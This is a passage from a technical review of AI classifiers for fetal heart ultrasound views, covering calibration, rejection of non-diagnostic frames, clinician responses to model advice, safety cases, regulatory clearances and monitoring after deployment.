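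Calculating a separate cutoff for each view gives both views 95% coverage, but it raises the share of frames that get both labels from about 3% to 31%. *Reliable Multi-View Learning with Conformal Prediction for Aortic Stenosis Classification in Echocardiography* (2024) describes the same trade-off between coverage and set size for a valve disease in adult hearts. A separate 95% cutoff also needs at least 19 calibration frames of the rare view, because with fewer, the program would have to include that view in every set.

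### Calibration at another hospital

A threshold chosen at one hospital may not work at another. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable AI for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (Imanov, 2026) reviews 78 studies and reports a calibration error of 0.08 on data like the training data and 0.17 after a change of hospital or machine. Only 19 of the studies reported calibration. If a model were overconfident by 17 points at every level, the labels it gave an 80% probability would be right only 63% of the time.

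These figures are hard to check. The review's reference list has 75 entries, fewer than the 78 studies it covers, and only about ten of them describe models or datasets for fetal ultrasound. The list does not identify the 78 studies or the 19 that reported calibration. A simple search did not find two of the listed fetal works, a dataset called PRENATAL and a method called FedFetal. Imanov states that the extracted data are available online, but the two averages are weak evidence until someone traces them to named studies.

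Studies in other fields found changes in the same direction:

- In *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion 2 Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*, the calibration error was 6.1% on images from the original source and 21.1% on an outside collection. Temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each class, fitted only on the original source, lowered these to 3.4% and 11.6%.
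- In *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms*, which classifies electrical heart tracings, the error rose from 0.124 to 0.210 at an outside site. It was largest there for the two rarest labels.
- For handwritten digits, *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports a rise from about 1.5% to 16.2% on a different collection.

The skin result suggests that calibrating at the original hospital helps elsewhere but is not enough. A hospital that adopts a view classifier should recalibrate it on its own scans, with enough 3VT frames to check the pair.

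### Frames with no diagnostic content

Some frames show only amniotic fluid or a shadow, or are empty because the probe has left the skin. A classifier whose only classes are standard views must still label each of these frames as one of those views. Adding a "non-target" class helps with the kinds of non-target frame included in training, but the classifier may still assign a high probability to a standard view when it receives an unfamiliar kind.

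Zhang (2024), in *Self-supervised Representation Learning for Trustworthy Ultrasound Video Analysis*, tested ways to detect such frames. Zhang trained a network on 13 fetal views so that the features of each view pointed in a distinct direction. A second network, trained alongside the first, keeps the features of each view close together. The program rejects a new frame if the angle between its features and the nearest view's direction is too large.

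The test used 1,085 frames with no clear anatomy, and each method's threshold was set to catch 95% of them. Rejecting frames with a low highest softmax probability also discarded 25.8% of the frames that did show a view, compared with 9.2% for Zhang's method.

Among the heart views, the method wrongly rejected 5.6% of LVOT frames, 11.1% of 4CV frames, 15.9% of 3VT frames and 16.1% of RVOT frames. The 3VT rate is consistent with 10 of 63 frames, compared with 12 for the method Zhang started from, so there is little evidence of a gain for that view.

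The empty frames were also easy to recognise, because Zhang chose ones with no clear anatomy. When the program searched ordinary video for extra 4CV frames, it accepted some with features of other heart views, including the 3VT. *Dual Conditioned Diffusion Models for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) instead tests whether a model trained on five heart views rejects frames of the head, abdomen and femur. Neither test shows whether a detector would reject a 3VT frame with a hidden trachea.

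A measure that detects unfamiliar images well may still be poor at identifying which images to refer. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, compared eight measures of uncertainty, using networks trained to recognise either the fetal plane or something else about the image, such as the scanner. The scanner networks were best at detecting images from other hospitals. But the plane classifier's own uncertainty was generally better for deciding when it should not answer, perhaps because an image from a new machine can still be easy to classify. A hospital may therefore need one measure to detect changes in its images and another to decide which ones to refer.

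Rejecting too many images is also a problem. *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (Wong, Ngo and colleagues, 2024) cites an eye-screening system that rejected 21% of images for poor quality, although human readers found them acceptable.

### The septal defect experiment

Whether referral works also depends on how clinicians respond to the model. Day, Matthew and colleagues (2024) at King's College London tested this in *Interaction between clinicians and artificial intelligence to detect fetal atrioventricular septal defects*, using a model that labels four-chamber view images as normal or as showing an atrioventricular septal defect. They had trained and tested the model on 121,130 images from 173 scans.

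Ten clinicians took part: two consultant fetal cardiologists, five sonographers and three trainee doctors. Each judged 500 images from 36 fetuses. They saw every image four times, in random order, with different amounts of advice. They knew that half the images showed the defect and how accurate the model was.

The model alone was right on 79.8% of the images. The table gives the clinicians' accuracy.

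| What the clinicians saw | All images | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 84.4% | 86.5% | 76.1% |
| Image and the model's label | 86.5% | 90.8% | 69.3% |
| The same, with the model's probability | 85.0% | 90.1% | 64.9% |
| The same, with the probability and a heat map | 85.8% | 90.7% | 66.4% |

The paper gives the last figure as 64.4%, but this is probably a misprint. The sensitivity and specificity it reports for those images give 66.4%, which is also the midpoint of the figure's confidence interval.

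The model's label helped overall, even though it was less accurate than the clinicians. Accuracy rose from 77.7% to 81.0% among the trainees and from 87.3% to 88.8% among the others. But wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 7 points, and by more when the probability was also shown, although the team had used temperature scaling to calibrate it. Day and colleagues suggest that the extra information made wrong advice seem more credible.

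The statistical tests treated the images as independent, but the 101 images the model got wrong may come from only a few fetuses. The clinicians also judged single still images, and defects were far more common than they are in screening.

The experiment didn't test deferral, since the clinicians judged every image, but its results give a rough upper limit on the combined accuracy of model and clinicians. If a rule had referred exactly the 101 images that the model got wrong, and clinicians had judged them without advice, accuracy would have been about 95%. No real rule could pick out the errors so precisely. It is probably best to hide the model's label on referred images until the clinician has decided.

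### Are the referred images too hard for clinicians as well?

One objection to deferral is that it sends the hardest images to clinicians who also disagree about them. The King's College London results support this. Without advice, clinicians were right on 86.5% of the images the model got right but only 76.1% of those it got wrong.

In the example with equal classes and $d=2$, the model would have mislabelled 34% of the frames it referred. A clinician who relied on the same evidence would do no better, and the total error would return to 16%. If the clinician had more evidence and mislabelled 10% of the referred frames, the total error would be about 8%.

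The threshold should allow for clinicians' errors. If clinicians mislabel a fraction $e$ of the referred frames, referral is worthwhile when $p$ is below $1-C_R/C_E-e$. With $e=10\%$, the 80% threshold falls to 70%.

A clinician can often get more evidence from the video. Day, Venturini and colleagues (2025) studied second reviews of scans from 24 healthy fetuses and 24 with heart defects in *Video Clip Extraction From Fetal Ultrasound Scans Using Artificial Intelligence*. Each fetus had been scanned twice, once with the sonographer saving still images and once with a view classifier running. For each of five heart views, the software chose the nine best frames and cut a five-second clip around each, merging clips that overlapped.

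Five experts reviewed the stills and the clips separately and called each scan normal, abnormal or uncertain. In the table, a fetus counts as abnormal if either the original manual scan or the second review flagged it.

| Second review | "Uncertain" counted as | Defects found | Healthy fetuses cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79.2% | 91.7% |
| Still images | Normal | 89.2% | 83.3% |
| Still images | Abnormal | 97.5% | 45.0% |
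| Video clips | Normal | 97.5% | 76.7% |
| Video clips | Abnormal | 99.2% | 60.0% |

The results imply that the experts answered "uncertain" in about 35% of reviews of stills and 15% of reviews of clips. This difference supports using video for hard cases, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of movement, because the clips came from a different scan and covered far more of the heart than the stills.

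The still image of the 3VT was missing for 7 of the 48 fetuses, while the software supplied at least one 3VT clip for every fetus. The software had labeled these clips as 3VT itself, so this does not prove that every fetus had a usable view.

The extra detection came with many false alarms. Even with "uncertain" counted as normal, adding clip review would flag about 233 of every 1,000 healthy fetuses, up from 83 with the original scan alone. Day and colleagues think this is probably too many for current clinical use. Several of them co-founded a company that plans to sell the software.

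Clip review took a median of 3.75 minutes, compared with 1 minute for stills and an estimated 20 minutes for the whole scan. The experts reviewed every scan in the study. Referring only uncertain scans would take less of their time and might cause fewer false alarms, but the study did not test this.

Rescanning can provide evidence that the stored video lacks, but only while the patient is still there. The program should therefore flag uncertain views during the scan, and flag each view as a whole rather than frame by frame. The UCSF screening scans each had about 35 frames showing the 3VV or 3VT, so referring a third of them would mean about 12 referrals per scan. One clear 3VT frame is enough for a completeness check, so the program needs to alert the operator only if no frame passes.

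The alert should also help the operator find the view. In the clinic test by Wong and colleagues, four medical students scanned volunteers with help from a program that detected standard planes. The students could tell when they were close to a plane, but three of them wanted to know which way to move the probe. They also asked for a faster program, since it took about 1.2 seconds per frame. At that speed, a sweep could pass through the 3VT before the program checked any frame of it.

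## Evidence to require before a screening model is used

A wrong view label harms a fetus only through what the software or the operator does next, so the evidence to require depends on how a screening programme uses the classifier. The simplest way to choose that evidence is to start from a missed defect and work back to the errors that could cause it.

### From a wrong view to a missed defect

Suppose an operator records a clear 3VV but stops the sweep before reaching the arches. A completeness check can then do harm in four steps:

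1. The classifier labels one or more of the 3VV frames as 3VT.
2. The program marks the 3VT as obtained and gives no warning.
3. The operator ends the scan without having looked at the arches.
4. If the fetus has a defect that shows only there, screening misses it.

*The Additional Role of the 3-Vessels and Trachea View in Screening* (Gireadă, Socolov and colleagues, 2022) describes a fetus with a gap in the aortic arch. The four-chamber view seemed normal, and in the three-vessel view (3VV) the aorta was only slightly smaller than the pulmonary artery. In the three-vessels and trachea view (3VT), however, the sonographers could not get the two arches to form a V. If a program had already accepted a 3VV frame as the 3VT, they would have had less reason to keep looking.

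A correct classifier can also cause problems when the heart is abnormal. In another fetus, which had tetralogy of Fallot (a combination of four defects) and a blocked pulmonary artery, a single large aorta appeared in place of the V. A program that waits for a normal 3VT would keep prompting the operator for a view that this fetus does not have. It needs a rule for such cases, for example referral to a specialist if the operator cannot get the view on a second attempt.

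When a second program looks for defects, a frame from the wrong view can cause it to miss one without the operator deciding anything. Suppose a detector misses 10% of arch defects when it receives a 3VT frame and 70% when it receives a 3VV frame. If a fifth of its frames are really 3VV, it misses 22% overall. Combining many frames gives some protection. Athalye and colleagues found that some errors on single images did not change the result for the whole scan.

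### How much detection is at stake

Gireadă and colleagues looked back at routine scans from 1,596 pregnancies in private clinics in Romania and identified 46 fetuses with heart defects. The 4CV alone detected 22 of these (47.8%), and adding the 3VT detected 11 more, for a total of 33 (71.7%).

If a program wrongly passed the 3VT in a tenth of scans, and every such scan lost the whole benefit of the view, detection would fall by 2.4 points. That is about one of the 46 fetuses. More generally, the loss is

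$$\text{loss}=G\times a\times w\times s$$

where $G$ is the 23.9 points that the 3VT adds, $a$ is the share of scans in which the operator has not yet obtained a usable 3VT, $w$ is the chance that the program passes such a scan, and $s$ is the chance that a warning would have led the operator to get the view. The figure of 2.4 points takes $a\times w$ as 10% and $s$ as 100%. If operators lacked the view in 20% of scans, the program passed 30% of those, and warnings worked 80% of the time, the loss would be about 1.1 points.

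The 2.4 points are an upper limit only if wrong passes are no more common in fetuses with defects than in healthy ones. They may well be more common, because abnormal hearts are harder to classify. If the program wrongly passed a fifth of the fetuses whose defects show only in the 3VT, the loss would be 4.8 points.

The calculation also assumes that no other view reveals the defect. Gireadă and colleagues compared the 3VT with the 4CV alone, but many programmes also require the outflow tract views. They cite a meta-analysis in which adding the 3VT to the 4CV and both outflow tracts raised detection from 58% to 73.5%. Losing a tenth of that gain would lower detection by about 1.6 percentage points. The loss would be smaller still if the 3VV frame showed some of the same defects, which it may.

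With only 46 affected fetuses, the gain is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 14 to 38 points, so a tenth of the gain could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 3.8 points. The scans were also better than usual, with three specially trained sonographers and 45 minutes for each patient. The babies had no routine heart ultrasound after birth, so some defects may have gone unnoticed, which would make both detection rates look too high.

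The loss could be larger among serious defects. Of the 14 defects the study classed as major, 9 were found through the 3VT. Missing a tenth of those 9 would lower the detection rate for major defects by 6.4 percentage points. However, the "major" category was broad and included a mild narrowing of the pulmonary valve.

### Turning the harm into requirements

A screening programme has to decide how much lost detection it will accept. If it accepts half a percentage point, the product $a\times w\times s$ must stay below about 2.1%. In the King's College London study of video clips described earlier, the stored stills lacked a 3VT in 7 of 48 fetuses, or about 15%. We double this to be cautious, which gives $a=30\%$. If every warning works, the software can then wrongly pass at most 7% of the scans that lack a 3VT.

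This limit is per scan. If a scan has 28 3VV frames and errors are independent, the limit corresponds to a pair confusion rate of only 0.26% per frame. A program could tolerate a higher rate per frame if it required several 3VT frames before passing the view.

The opposite error, failing to recognise a real 3VT, wastes the operator's time. It should have a looser limit but still needs one, because operators who see too many false warnings will start to ignore them. The table gives example requirements for a completeness check. Only the 7% comes from the calculation above, and a programme would have to set the other numbers itself.

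| What the test measures | Example limit |
|---|---|
| Scans with a 3VV but no usable 3VT that the program passes | Below 7% |
| Scans with a usable 3VT that the program does not recognise | Below 15% |
| Recall for each view separately | At least 85% |
| All of these in fetuses with heart defects | The same limits |
| All of these at a hospital that played no part in development | The same limits |
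| Scans that the program cannot judge | Below 5%, and counted in the results |

Each limit should apply to the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval. By the earlier calculation, 42 scans with no errors would be enough to show an error rate below 7%.

Performance on abnormal hearts needs a separate test because view recall can drop sharply on them, as it did from 75.7% to 58.4% in the September 2026 study. The test should concentrate on defects that change the view being tested. For example, a test set made up mostly of hearts with holes between the ventricles would include many with a normal 3VT view.

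The dangerous confusion between 4CV and LVOT is accepting a 4CV frame as an LVOT, because transposition can look normal in the 4CV. A program that requires only some of the views needs limits only for errors that could make an incomplete exam appear to meet its requirements.

### Building a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method for making this argument about a component that learns from data. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* (Laher, Brackstone and colleagues, 2022) examined how well AMLAS suits healthcare.

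The method starts from safety requirements for the whole system. For fetal screening, one hazard is that a fetus leaves the clinic without an adequate look at the arches, and the requirement could be the half-point limit on lost detection. AMLAS then has six stages, which for a view classifier might go as follows:

1. **Scope.** The team describes where the classifier sits in the scan, who sees its output, and how its errors could lead to the hazard.
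2. **Requirements.** The team turns the half-point limit into measurable limits for the classifier, such as the 7% above.
3. **Data.** AMLAS asks whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Here that means routine screening scans, some fetuses with arch defects, labels checked against the full sweep, and enough fetuses with a usable 3VT.
4. **Learning.** The team records why it chose its network, loss and threshold, including how it traded one direction of confusion against the other.
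5. **Verification.** Each requirement gets at least one test of its own.
6. **Deployment.** The team checks that the classifier still meets the limits on real scanners, and that operators act on its warnings.

Every stage adds a claim to the argument, with its context and the evidence for it. One claim might be that the program wrongly passes fewer than 7% of scans that lack a 3VT. The context would be routine scans at 18 to 22 weeks on two named makes of machine, and the evidence would be test results on new fetuses. A hospital with a different make of machine could then see that the evidence does not cover its machine.

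Laher and colleagues worked through AMLAS with two manufacturers, one of a program that reads breast X-rays and one of a program that predicts who will need unplanned care. Both mostly judged safety by performance measures, without tracing those measures to specific hazards in the wider system. One manufacturer found it hard to separate better performance from better safety.

A view classifier's average recall can improve while it makes more of the errors that cause harm. In the earlier example, fully correcting for the imbalance raised average recall from 71% to 84%, but the harmful error in a completeness check became more common: the number of 3VV frames mislabelled as 3VT rose tenfold.

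The review is based on three one-hour workshops with each company. It supports the view that manufacturers can follow the method and that parts of it match what they already do. The workshops could not show whether the method prevents harm. English healthcare already had two safety standards, DCB0129 and DCB0160, that required a clinical safety case.

### What regulators have accepted

#### The BrightHeart View Classifier

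The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the BrightHeart View Classifier in May 2025. Innolitics' *BrightHeart View Classifier* (2025) reproduces the agency's letter and the company's public summary. The software labels standard views in fetal heart images and clips, picks out example frames, and checks whether a scan meets the clinic's protocol. It is cleared as an adjunct, an aid to trained staff who acquire and interpret the scan themselves.

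The FDA reviewed the software through the 510(k) route, which required the company to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to a product already on the market, not that it improves the detection of heart defects. The comparison product was Sonix Health, which classifies views of the adult heart.

The main evidence was a bench test, which runs the software on stored images without operators or patients. BrightHeart used 2,290 images and video frames from 579 examinations at eight centres in the United States and France. None of these examinations had been used in training. A sonographer and a specialist in high-risk pregnancy supplied the reference standard.

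Mean sensitivity across the views was 0.939, with a 95% interval of 0.917 to 0.960, and mean specificity was 0.984. The summary reports similar results across machine makes, stages of pregnancy and several other groups. The lower limit for specificity was slightly lower for Asian and Black mothers, possibly because few were included.

The summary gives no figures for individual views or pairs, and the averages could mask a serious problem. If the mean covered five views, four of them could have a sensitivity of 98% and the fifth only 77.5%. Specificity is even less informative about how often the classifier confuses a particular pair. Suppose specificity for the 3VT equals the mean of 98.4%, and a fifth of the images of other views are 3VV. The classifier would label 8% of the 3VV images as 3VT if all its false 3VT labels fell on them, and 0% if none did.

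The clearance includes a predetermined change control plan, which lets BrightHeart make listed changes without a new application if it runs the agreed tests. The company may retrain the network, adjust its thresholds, add three makes of ultrasound machine, extend the range of gestational ages, and add two short-axis views of the heart. Short-axis views were among the most confused in the adult study *EV9V*, so adding them could create a new look-alike pair.

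For each change, the plan requires performance tests on new data and a comparison of the old and new versions. These are sensible safeguards, but mean recall can rise even when recall for one view falls.

In June 2025 the FDA cleared a second version, 24 days after receiving the application. According to Innolitics, the main difference is an optional web page for viewing the results. The algorithm was identical, so the company relied on the same bench test. The software is not for use in twin or other multiple pregnancies.

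#### Fetoly-Heart

Fetoly-Heart, made by the French company Diagnoly, received FDA clearance in September 2024. It analyses the live ultrasound image and shows which views the operator has obtained. Its main output is a check of whether the set of views is complete, according to Innolitics' *FETOLY-HEART* (2024).

Fetoly-Heart puts 3VV and 3VT in one class, called 3VX, so it doesn't have to distinguish them. It then looks for nine features within that view, including the trachea, the aortic arch and the ductal arch. The two products that Diagnoly used for comparison, Sonio Detect and GE's SonoLystLive, also have a single 3VX class.

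Merging the views this way keeps the information a completeness check needs, as long as the program requires the trachea and the arches. The dangerous error is then the software detecting a trachea where none is visible. Innolitics reports results from 2,288 images of 480 patients at seven sites. Sensitivity was at least 97.6% and specificity at least 98.3% for every view, and the corresponding minimums for every feature were 90.3% and 99.0%.

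These are minimums rather than averages, so they are more informative about the weakest view than BrightHeart's figures. But a live scan contains many frames. If 200 three-vessel frames showed no trachea, a specificity of 99% would still allow about two false detections, and one might be enough for the software to tick the box. A buyer should ask in how many frames the software must detect a trachea before it ticks the box, and how often it does so wrongly over a whole scan.

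Fetoly-Heart also saves the images behind each tick so the operator can check them, which is a useful protection if operators have time to look. Its change plan allows the company to add or remove features, so a clinic should confirm after each update that the trachea is still on the list.

#### The rules in the US, EU and UK

The FDA's clearance letter gives BrightHeart continuing duties to register the product, report harmful events linked to it and follow the agency's quality rules. A revised version of those rules took effect in February 2026.

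In the European Union, medical software needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires a clinical evaluation and a plan for surveillance after release. BrightHeart's platform received its CE mark in June 2026, according to the company's announcement, reported in *CE Mark Granted to BrightHeart's Prenatal AI Platform* (Hodson, 2026). The EU's AI Act adds requirements for many AI medical devices, including requirements on data quality and human oversight, but these were not due to apply before August 2027.

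Great Britain has its own medical device regulations, dating from 2002, and its surveillance rules have been stricter since June 2025. All these laws cover medical devices or AI in general. They set no numerical limit on how often a model may confuse one ultrasound view with another, so a screening programme that wants such a limit has to write it into its own purchasing requirements.

### Tests closer to practice

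Studies of whole systems test whether software can tell a healthy heart from an abnormal one. That is closer to what matters to a family than whether the software labels a view correctly, but the results usually don't show which step went wrong.

The systematic review *Artificial intelligence-enabled prenatal ultrasound for the detection of fetal cardiac abnormalities* covers 15 studies with 30,121 fetuses and reports a pooled sensitivity of 89% and a pooled specificity of 91%. It found no randomised trials and no prospective studies of whether the software works in practice, and only two of the 15 studies took place in community screening.

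The reviewers rated the certainty of this evidence as low. Where a study tested several models, they used the one with the highest specificity, which probably makes the pooled specificity too high. Abnormal hearts made up 0.9% of one dataset and between 30% and 60% of others. Adherence was good on only 18 of the 51 items in TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist that includes an item on class imbalance. Two of the reviewers advise a company that makes ultrasound software.

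#### The Dutch test

In the review's only external evaluation, Athalye and colleagues ran the UCSF model on routine Dutch scans of 42 healthy fetuses and 66 with severe heart defects. Screening had missed 31 of the 66, and the model flagged 27 of those 31. Three experts who saw only the stored images, without knowing the diagnosis, found 11 of the 31 on average.

The reported sensitivity of 91% and specificity of 78% appear to exclude two scans that had too few usable images for the model to classify. The percentages match 59 of 65 affected fetuses and 32 of 41 healthy ones. With all 108 scans counted, the model correctly identified 89% of the affected fetuses and 76% of the healthy ones.

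The model flagged all 14 missed defects that had technically poor images. It may have detected the defects or responded to the poor image quality. Either could be useful in screening, since a possible defect and a poor image both call for another look. To tell which it was, a team would need to test the model on healthy scans of equally poor quality.

The model also flagged 16 of 19 defects it had not been trained on. The F-score for view classification was lower in abnormal hearts (0.85) than in healthy ones (0.96), which supports a separate requirement for abnormal hearts.

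The test provides little evidence about 3VV and 3VT, because the Dutch protocol did not include the 3VT. The expert still found a 3VT in six of the healthy scans, and the model did in three. For the abnormal hearts, the published averages add up to about 158 labelled frames per fetus for the expert and 261 for the model. The expert and the model evidently did not label the same set of frames, so readers cannot calculate a confusion rate from these counts.

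Public agencies and charitable donors funded the work. The study tested the model at new hospitals, but the team included the model's developers, so the evaluation was not independent.

#### The study of 877 examinations

Zelop, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Fetal Ultrasound Findings*, tested BrightHeart's defect software on 877 stored examinations from 11 centres. The software checks for eight findings that suggest a severe heart defect and marks each as present, absent or inconclusive. A panel of children's heart specialists judged that 311 examinations had at least one of these findings.

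Measured against the panel, the software had a sensitivity of 98.7% and a specificity of 97.7%. Those figures exclude about 11 inconclusive examinations. For the 280 fetuses with known severe defects, the paper also reports a sensitivity of 96.8% with inconclusive examinations included. The software flagged 271 of these fetuses, classified 5 as clear and was inconclusive on 4.

This is a strong result on a large set of severe defects, but the mix of cases was far from routine. *Artificial intelligence system accurately detects fetal ultrasound findings* (Zelop, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues, 2025), a conference version, describes the share of suspicious examinations as artificially high. BrightHeart was also directly involved in the research. *AI Significantly Improves Detection of Prenatal Ultrasounds* (Lam-Rachlin, Punn and colleagues, 2025) lists BrightHeart as the affiliation of four people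 who co-wrote the conference version, including the company's chief technology officer.

The table applies the reported results to 1,000 routine pregnancies, 3 of them with a severe defect. It assumes that sensitivity and specificity would stay the same in routine screening, which is optimistic.

| Evidence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Severe defects found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled result of the 2025 review | 89% | 91% | 2.7 | 90 |
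| Athalye and colleagues | 91% | 78% | 2.7 | 219 |
| Zelop and colleagues | 97% | 97.7% | 2.9 | 23 |

The three rows differ little in the number of defects detected but almost tenfold in the number of false alarms, which would determine whether specialist clinics could cope with the referrals.

#### In the clinic

Two conference papers from February 2026 describe BrightHeart's software in live use at a New York centre. *Validation of an AI Software for Major CHD Screening* (Lam-Rachlin, Fox and colleagues, 2026) studied consecutive scans over seven months, with the software's results displayed on a tablet beside the ultrasound machine. *Impact of AI Support on Completion of Fetal Cardiac Screening* (Lam-Rachlin, Rebarber and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,449 scans from before and after the centre began using the software.

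Both studies count a scan as complete if it has at least two seconds of video of the 4CV, the LVOT and the RVOT. The rule doesn't require a 3VV or a 3VT, so confusing those two views cannot produce a false "complete", but the software would also give no warning if the operator never reached the arches. Under this rule, the confusion to check for is between the 4CV and the LVOT. In the first study, the software looked for defects only after a scan had passed the completeness check, so a 4CV clip accepted as an LVOT could affect both steps.

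Comparing scans from before and after a new tool is introduced can show that operators record more views. People who do not know which scans the software assisted should check that those views are correctly identified, since otherwise the software's mistakes would count as improvements.

### Are averages enough?

Manufacturers and regulators have a reasonable case for relying on overall results. The software assists an operator who still sees every image, so its value depends on how well clinicians perform with it, which a confusion matrix cannot measure. *Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Software* (2025) tested this by having obstetricians and specialists in high-risk pregnancy read 200 examinations, half of them with a suspicious finding. The conference version by Lam-Rachlin and colleagues reports that the software significantly improved these readers' detection of suspicious scans.

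Setting a limit for every pair would also be impractical. Six classes have 30 possible confusions, counting both directions. If a good classifier had a 95% chance of meeting each limit, and the results were independent, it would meet all 30 only 21% of the time. Rare pairs would need very large test sets. Companies might also merge classes to remove the difficult pairs from the results.

Review by a trained person is a weak safeguard against errors in a completeness check, because operators use the check to catch what they have overlooked. Operators who carefully checked every accepted frame would have little need for the program. In the septal defect experiment at King's College London, wrong advice also made clinicians less accurate than no advice did. Good results for defect detection do not show that a view classifier is reliable when a clinic uses it on its own.

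The sensible compromise is to require error rates for specific pairs of views only where confusing them would change the patient's care. Most completeness checks would need this evidence for one or two pairs, each with a strict limit on errors in one direction. Overall results are enough for the rest. Publishing the full confusion matrix would take a company very little extra work, since it needs nearly the same counts to calculate the averages.

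### Monitoring after release

Counting missed defects is too slow a way to notice that a classifier has got worse. A hospital that scans 5,000 pregnancies a year would see about 15 severe heart defects among them. If the detection rate fell by 2.4 percentage points, the hospital would miss one extra defect roughly every three years, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

View errors are common enough to monitor directly. Each quarter, a clinician could review 100 randomly chosen scans that the program passed as complete and count those without a usable 3VT. Suppose the normal rate is 2% and the hospital investigates if the count reaches six. A false alarm would then occur in about 1.5% of quarters. If the rate rose to 8%, the next quarterly review would have about an 82% chance of triggering an investigation.

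The hospital can also track some figures without new labels, such as the share of scans that pass and the number of 3VT frames per scan, for each machine and each operator. A sudden rise in passed scans after a software update might be an improvement, but it could also mean that the new version accepts 3VV frames more readily. These figures can only suggest where to look, so a clinician still has to check the images.

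Before switching to an updated version, the hospital should run both versions on the same recent scans and review the ones on which they disagree about the 3VT. This takes far fewer reviews than a full new test, though it misses errors that both versions make. The manufacturer should also keep adding scans of new fetuses to its test set. If it chooses each new version by its score on the same images, that score will gradually overstate how well the model performs on new ones.

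Formal reporting of harmful events is likely to miss this kind of failure, because an undetected arch defect looks like an ordinary screening miss and staff may have no reason to suspect the software. The program should therefore store the frame it accepted for each view, along with the software version. After any missed defect, a clinician can open the frame recorded as the 3VT and check whether it shows that view.
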